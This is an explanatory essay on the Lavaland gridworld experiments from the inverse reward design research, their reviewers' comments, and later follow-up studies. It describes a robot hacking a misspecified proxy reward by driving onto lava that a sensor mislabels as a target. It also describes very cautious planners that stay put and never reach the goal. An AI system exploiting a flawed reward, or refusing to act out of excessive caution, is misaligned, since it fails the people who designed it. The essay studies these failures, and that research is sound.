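The robot can move north, south, east or west, and each square is dirt, grass, lava or a target. The true reward is higher when the robot reaches the target quickly, stays off the grass and avoids the lava. Training maps are 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. Deployment maps are 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava, which keeps the same ratio of dirt to grass. The researchers generated the maps at random but favoured those where neighbouring squares match, so terrain tends to come in patches. They also penalised maps that strayed from the intended proportions, so every deployment map had a similar amount of lava.

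The literal agent maximises the proxy reward. The other two agents infer a posterior over true rewards and plan for the worst case among samples from it. They differ only in how they estimate the normalising constant. One sums over a random sample of proxies and the other over trajectories. The experiments measure the share of runs in which each agent touches at least one lava square.

Even a robot that could not see lava would often avoid it by luck. If lava squares were scattered independently, a route of 10 squares would avoid them all 60 percent of the time, and a route of 20 squares 36 percent of the time. Lava in patches is even easier to avoid by luck, because the same amount lies in fewer places. The literal agent's score therefore makes its reward look more protective than it is.

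### Lava that the robot can sense

In two of the four conditions, the robot's sensors report the type of terrain directly.

The first condition tests for a negative side effect. The robot has one feature for each of the four terrains, including lava, but no training map contains lava. Every lava weight therefore leads to the same behaviour in training, so the robot can't trust the lava weight in its proxy reward.

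The second condition tests for reward hacking. The robot has six features, three from each of two sensors, and each sensor classifies each square as dirt, grass or target. The sensors always agree in training. On the deployment map, one sensor classifies lava as a target and the other as grass. If the proxy relies on the first sensor, a literal agent will head for the lava whenever the lava is closer than the real target.

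Suppose a target is worth +1 and grass −0.2. A candidate reward that relies entirely on the first sensor assigns lava +1, one that relies entirely on the second assigns it −0.2, and one that weights them equally assigns it +0.4. All three fit the training behaviour equally well and assign +1 to the real target. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore goes to the real target, which both sensors read as a target.

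In both conditions, the researchers picked the proxy rewards uniformly at random. In the story, Alice balances path length against time spent on grass, but a random reward could just as easily favour grass or penalise the target. It is also unclear whether the random draw included the lava weight. If it did, about half the proxies in the first condition would have penalised lava by chance, giving the literal agent some protection that Alice's robot lacked.

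### Lava hidden in the observations

A designer who has forgotten about lava is unlikely to have built a lava sensor, so in the other two conditions the robot observes each square as a list of 50 numbers. These numbers are a random draw from the terrain's own multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in 50 dimensions. Two squares of grass therefore look similar but not identical, and the robot has never encountered the distribution for lava.

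The designer intends rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers tried two ways of turning these into a proxy reward.

With *raw observations*, the researchers drew 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares and used linear regression to find 50 weights that predict a square's value from its numbers. The value these weights give lava is arbitrary because the examples included no lava. If it is higher than dirt's value, the literal agent has a reason to cross lava, and if it is higher than the target's, the agent has a reason to stay on the lava.

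With *classifier features*, a classifier labels each square as dirt, grass or target, and the three values apply to those labels. It has no label for lava, so it must give every lava square one of those three.

The robot can be uncertain about lava even without a feature for it. Suppose one of the 50 numbers were temperature, which is about the same for dirt, grass and the target but much higher for lava. Training would provide little evidence about the weight on temperature, so some plausible candidate rewards would penalise hot squares heavily. The same uncertainty can arise from a combination of numbers. The average observations for the three training terrains can determine the reward in at most three of the 50 dimensions, and lava's average will almost certainly differ from theirs in some of the others. Random variation within each terrain provides a little more evidence, but much of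 the uncertainty remains.

This argument holds only if the readings have many more dimensions than there are terrains. If the robot read only red, green and blue, the reading for the yellow target would be the sum of the readings for red lava and green grass. A target worth +1 and grass worth −0.2 would then fix the value of lava at +1.2. The robot would be confident that lava was better than the target, and planning for the worst case would not help because all the candidate reward functions would agree on that value.

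### Results

The published results are bar charts, with no exact rates in the text or in a table. They give the direction of each result and a rough scale:

| Condition | What happened | Top of the chart's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect, with a lava sensor | Inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal agent | 40% of runs |
| Reward hacking, with two sensors | Inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal agent | 40% of runs |
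| Hidden terrain, raw observations | Much the same as the first two conditions | 80% of runs |
| Hidden terrain, classifier features | Every method did much worse than with raw observations | 80% of runs |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that their method "reliably" avoids both kinds of failure when the features directly indicate the terrain type. They consider it important that the same inference procedure handled both, since an agent would not need to know in advance whether its designer had forgotten a term or chosen a bad measurement. In their discussion, they do not favour either way of estimating the normalising constant.

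The raw-observation result is the most encouraging of the four because the robot had no feature for lava and still avoided it about as well as in the first condition. The first condition gave the robot a feature for lava even though its designer had forgotten about lava, which made the problem much easier than it would be in practice.

### Why the classifier made the task harder

The literal agent did worse with the classifier than with raw observations because a single mislabelled square can mislead it. If each lava square had an independent one-in-three chance of being labelled as a target, a map of 100 squares, which would have five lava squares, would have an 87 percent chance of containing at least one that looked like a target. If that square is closer than the real target, the robot drives to it. With raw observations, lava can get a high, middling or low value.

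Inverse reward design did worse for a different reason. The proxy reward is computed from the classifier's labels, but the candidates for the true reward are weighted sums of the 50 raw numbers. The robot therefore has to explain behaviour based on labels using rewards that don't use the labels.

Suppose the classifier used only greenness and labelled a square as grass whenever the reading was above 0.5. Squares with readings of 0.49 and 0.51 would differ in value by 0.3, while squares with readings of 0 and 0.49 would have the same value. No weighted sum can do this, because it changes by the same amount for each extra unit of greenness. The robot can therefore find only candidates that roughly reproduce the behaviour, and it has to find enough different ones to reveal its uncertainty about lava. If its samples are all alike, lava may be harmless under every one of them, and the worst-case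 planner will have no reason to avoid it.

Finding a candidate reward that reproduces the training behaviour is much easier with raw observations. The proxy is itself a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so at least one candidate reproduces that behaviour exactly.

The classifier is probably closer to how engineers build robots, since people can more easily assign a value to "grass" than to the 17th number in a list. The condition therefore exposes a practical weakness, because a robot can fail to account for its uncertainty when its designer describes the world in different terms from those used in its inference procedure, even if the designer's values for familiar terrain are correct.

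### Inference or caution?

The experiment compares a literal agent with agents that both infer a posterior and plan cautiously. No agent does only one of these, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Alice's robot takes the shortcut across lava if it plans with its average weights, so inference alone would not have kept it off the lava. Caution alone might have, because Alice's reward didn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. A cautious robot that had never seen her reward would have been just as wary of lava, provided it already knew that dirt was worth −1.

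The Lavaland robot did not start with that knowledge about dirt. Suppose its prior allows every terrain the same range of weights. If the robot skips the inference and assumes the worst case for each square, dirt and lava look equally bad, so it takes the shortest route even if it crosses lava. But the planner also used a reference point, so this is not a good argument that inference matters.

That reference point was the average features of the robot's training behaviour. If that behaviour consists almost entirely of crossing dirt, then dirt scores close to zero under any weights, including weights drawn straight from the prior. Lava scores badly under at least some of them. A robot with this reference point could therefore avoid lava without inferring anything about the true reward. It would have no reason to think that the target was better than dirt, so it might never go there. It could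 still have had a perfect score, because the experiment counted only contact with lava.

It would have helped to compare two more agents, one that draws its weights from the prior and uses the same cautious planner, and one that avoids any square unlike those it saw in training. The second agent could probably detect the lava in every condition, even with two sensors, because no training square reads as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. It would differ from inverse reward design on unfamiliar terrain whose value the robot can work out. For example, if Alice's robot had learned separate weights for softness and colour, it could judge a new combination of the two, while the second agent would avoid it.

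The researchers chose the planner by comparing several on the side-effect and reward-hacking tasks, which are also the first two conditions of the main experiment. Those two results therefore likely overstate the method's performance somewhat. The hidden-terrain conditions were not part of the comparison, which is another reason to put more weight on the result with raw observations.

The preliminary comparison also suggests that the results depend heavily on the planner. Its chart's scale goes up to 80 percent of runs, twice the maximum on the main chart for the same two tasks, so the robot appears to have touched lava quite often when the same inference was used with a poorly chosen planner.

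### A designer who never designs anything

The researchers drew the proxies at random in the first two conditions and fixed their values in advance in the other two, so nobody wrote a reward by testing and revising it. The experiment therefore tests how an agent uses a proxy it is given, but not whether real designers choose proxies the way the likelihood assumes.

The random proxies make this gap wider. If one of them sends the robot through the grass, the robot will infer that its designer likes grass, although the true reward in Lavaland penalises it. Counting lava contact does not detect this error. Measuring how well the robot served its designer would have required measuring the true reward it earned, and a random proxy would often have led it to take the wrong route on familiar terrain.

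A random proxy is a reasonable choice for the narrower question of whether the robot can distrust an untested weight. The robot should be wary of lava regardless of how the designer values grass, so varying the proxy checks that the result does not depend on one convenient set of weights.

### What lava contact leaves out

Unless it starts on lava, a robot that never moves gets the same score on this measure as one that finds a safe route to the target, because neither touches lava. The score also doesn't depend on the length of any detour, the amount of grass the robot crosses, or whether it touches one square of lava or ten.

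This is a serious omission for a cautious agent, because excessive caution can make an agent stay put. Liampas plotted the routes of two very cautious planners in a 12×12 gridworld with walls and several goals. Both tended to stay close to their starting square because the uncertainty of moving outweighed the expected reward. They might still have scored very well by the standard of the Lavaland experiment.

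*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) treats the trade-off as a choice for the user. It looks for the behaviour that maximises

λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (average value in the worst cases).

Both averages are over candidate rewards, which can come from demonstrations or from inverse reward design. The "worst cases" might be the worst 5 percent. At λ = 1 the agent ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. The average over the worst cases is called *conditional value at risk*. Unlike the worst-percentile measure that the 2017 planner approximates, it reflects how bad the outcomes beyond the percentile are, so a rare catastrophe counts for more than a rare inconvenience.

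One of the paper's examples closely resembles Lavaland. A demonstrator crosses white squares and avoids red ones, but gives no demonstration in one corner of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red. The robot draws 2,000 candidate rewards from its posterior. If it measures each candidate relative to the demonstration, it avoids red completely at λ = 0, the most cautious setting, and becomes more willing to take the shortcut as λ rises. Without that reference point, it crosses one red square even at λ = 0, because white squares might carry a penalty too and a long detour would cross many of them. The reference point also changed the most cautious agent's behavior in Lavaland.

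*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* also suggests that caution need not reduce average performance much. In its second example, a factory has to decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but the costs have a long tail of expensive breakdowns, which grows as the machines age. An agent that ignores risk never replaces anything. Agents with lower values of λ sometimes do, and greatly reduce their worst losses while giving up only a little average value. The risk is one-sided, which is the situation Hadfield-Menell had in mind when he defended caution. The same paper warns that an agent concerned only with unlikely disasters can behave absurdly, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

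Measuring only lava contact would favour λ = 0 in the red-and-white grid, however long the detour. A better evaluation of Lavaland would also have reported the true reward, with a large penalty for lava, to show how far the robot went out of its way and whether the safety justified the detour.

### What the reviewers asked for

The three conference reviewers liked the problem more than the experiments. The first called the gridworlds "simple toy MDPs" (Markov decision processes) but thought they were suitable illustrations and that the researchers had run the experiments correctly. This reviewer recommended acceptance and wanted to see a real-world task with a reward written by a person.

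The second reviewer, who had been confused by the normalising constant, suspected that the researchers had implemented the right calculation but could not confirm it from the paper. The reviewer also asked how to choose the prior, which matters for Lavaland because the robot's beliefs about lava come from the prior, and the published experiments do not vary it.

The third reviewer noted that the method beat the original reward when combined with a planner that avoids risk. This describes the result more carefully than saying that the inference worked. The reviewer also found the account of the proxy rewards contradictory. In the submitted paper, the researchers said that they picked the proxies at random, then that most random rewards are uninteresting when the features are high-dimensional, and then that they used regression instead. The published version clears this up by assigning random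 proxies to the first two conditions and preset values to the other two.

The published paper uses two ways of approximating the posterior, down from three in the submitted version. The main chart now has a label on its vertical axis, which two reviewers had asked for. The third reviewer also asked what the error bars meant, but the published text still does not explain them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not add a real-world task. They acknowledge the simple environments as a limitation and name experiments with people as future work. The published description also omits the grid size, the number of runs, the value of β and the number of posterior samples the planner used. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess the last two, which can change a cautious robot's route.

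### Later experiments

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the four Lavaland conditions. Several later studies use the same likelihood in other settings, including He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, who applied it to a simplified driving task. These studies change other parts of the experiment too:

| Experiment | Who supplied the rewards | Was anything missing from training? | How the robot planned | Main measure |
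|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavaland | Random or preset | Yes, lava | Worst case | Contact with lava |
| Mindermann and colleagues | Simulated designer | No | Average reward | Regret |
| Ratner and colleagues | People recruited online | Only from individual maps | Average reward | Regret and design time |
| He and Dragan | Simulated designers and robotics experts | New traffic situations, but no new features | Average reward | Regret |
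| Liampas | Simulated designer | Yes, in one experiment | Average reward and cautious | Regret and variance |

Mindermann and colleagues ran ordinary inverse reward design as a baseline for their method of asking the designer questions. Their gridworld looks like Lavaland, but the same objects appear in new places on each test map, and the robot has some experience of every feature. They found that inverse reward design with a single training environment "remains too uncertain to generalize well". That uncertainty was useful in Lavaland because it kept the robot off the lava, but a robot that plans with its average reward needs to know more about the designer's preferences to choose good routes.

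The study by Ratner and colleagues comes closest to what the first reviewer wanted, because people wrote the rewards. It is also the best separate evidence for the inference, which reduced regret without a cautious planner. But participants saw all five terrains in the training set, so the study tested trade-offs between familiar terrains, not what the robot would do with a new one.

Work by He and Dragan replaces the coloured grid with a driving task, where more is at stake. A simulated car has to merge into the leftmost lane, past obstacles and other cars that travel at constant speed. Its reward has six features, including its progress and its distance from obstacles and other vehicles. The designer writes a reward that works in a few traffic situations, and the car uses the inverse reward design likelihood to infer which true rewards are plausible. It then searches a large collection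 of other situations for the one where it would learn the most from the designer's next answer, and asks for a reward that works there too.

The car tracks its beliefs using *particle filtering*. It keeps a set of candidate rewards, weights each one by its likelihood after every answer, and draws a new set according to those weights, so it doesn't have to restart the inference each time. Predicting how informative a situation will be is harder, because the car has to predict what the designer would write. He and Dragan simplify this by assuming that she would write the true reward, and they report that this works well in practice.

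The method improved the car's behaviour in held-out situations faster than the alternatives tested, and it found more difficult test cases. It tended to propose situations where the current reward failed. The experiments tested it with simulated designers, whose true reward was known, and with robotics experts, whose true reward was not available for comparison.

This is a different answer to Alice's problem. The Lavaland robot meets lava after deployment and has to be careful, while the car tries to find the equivalent of lava before deployment and show it to the designer. Mindermann and colleagues had suggested designing environments for this purpose. But the car can only propose situations from the collection it searches, so someone has to include the equivalent of lava in the simulator before the method can find it. He and Dragan warn that if deployment is drastically different from that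 collection, the car will still be exposed to failures nobody anticipated.

Liampas's experiment with new features is the closest to Lavaland's first condition. It used six batches of five maps, with two questions per batch. Some features were zero on every map in the early batches and took other values only later. Unlike the 2017 experiment, it tracked the true reward the robot earned. The robot also received answers about each new batch, so the results mostly show how quickly it could learn about new features, and are weaker evidence of how well it would cope with lava if nobody was available to ask.
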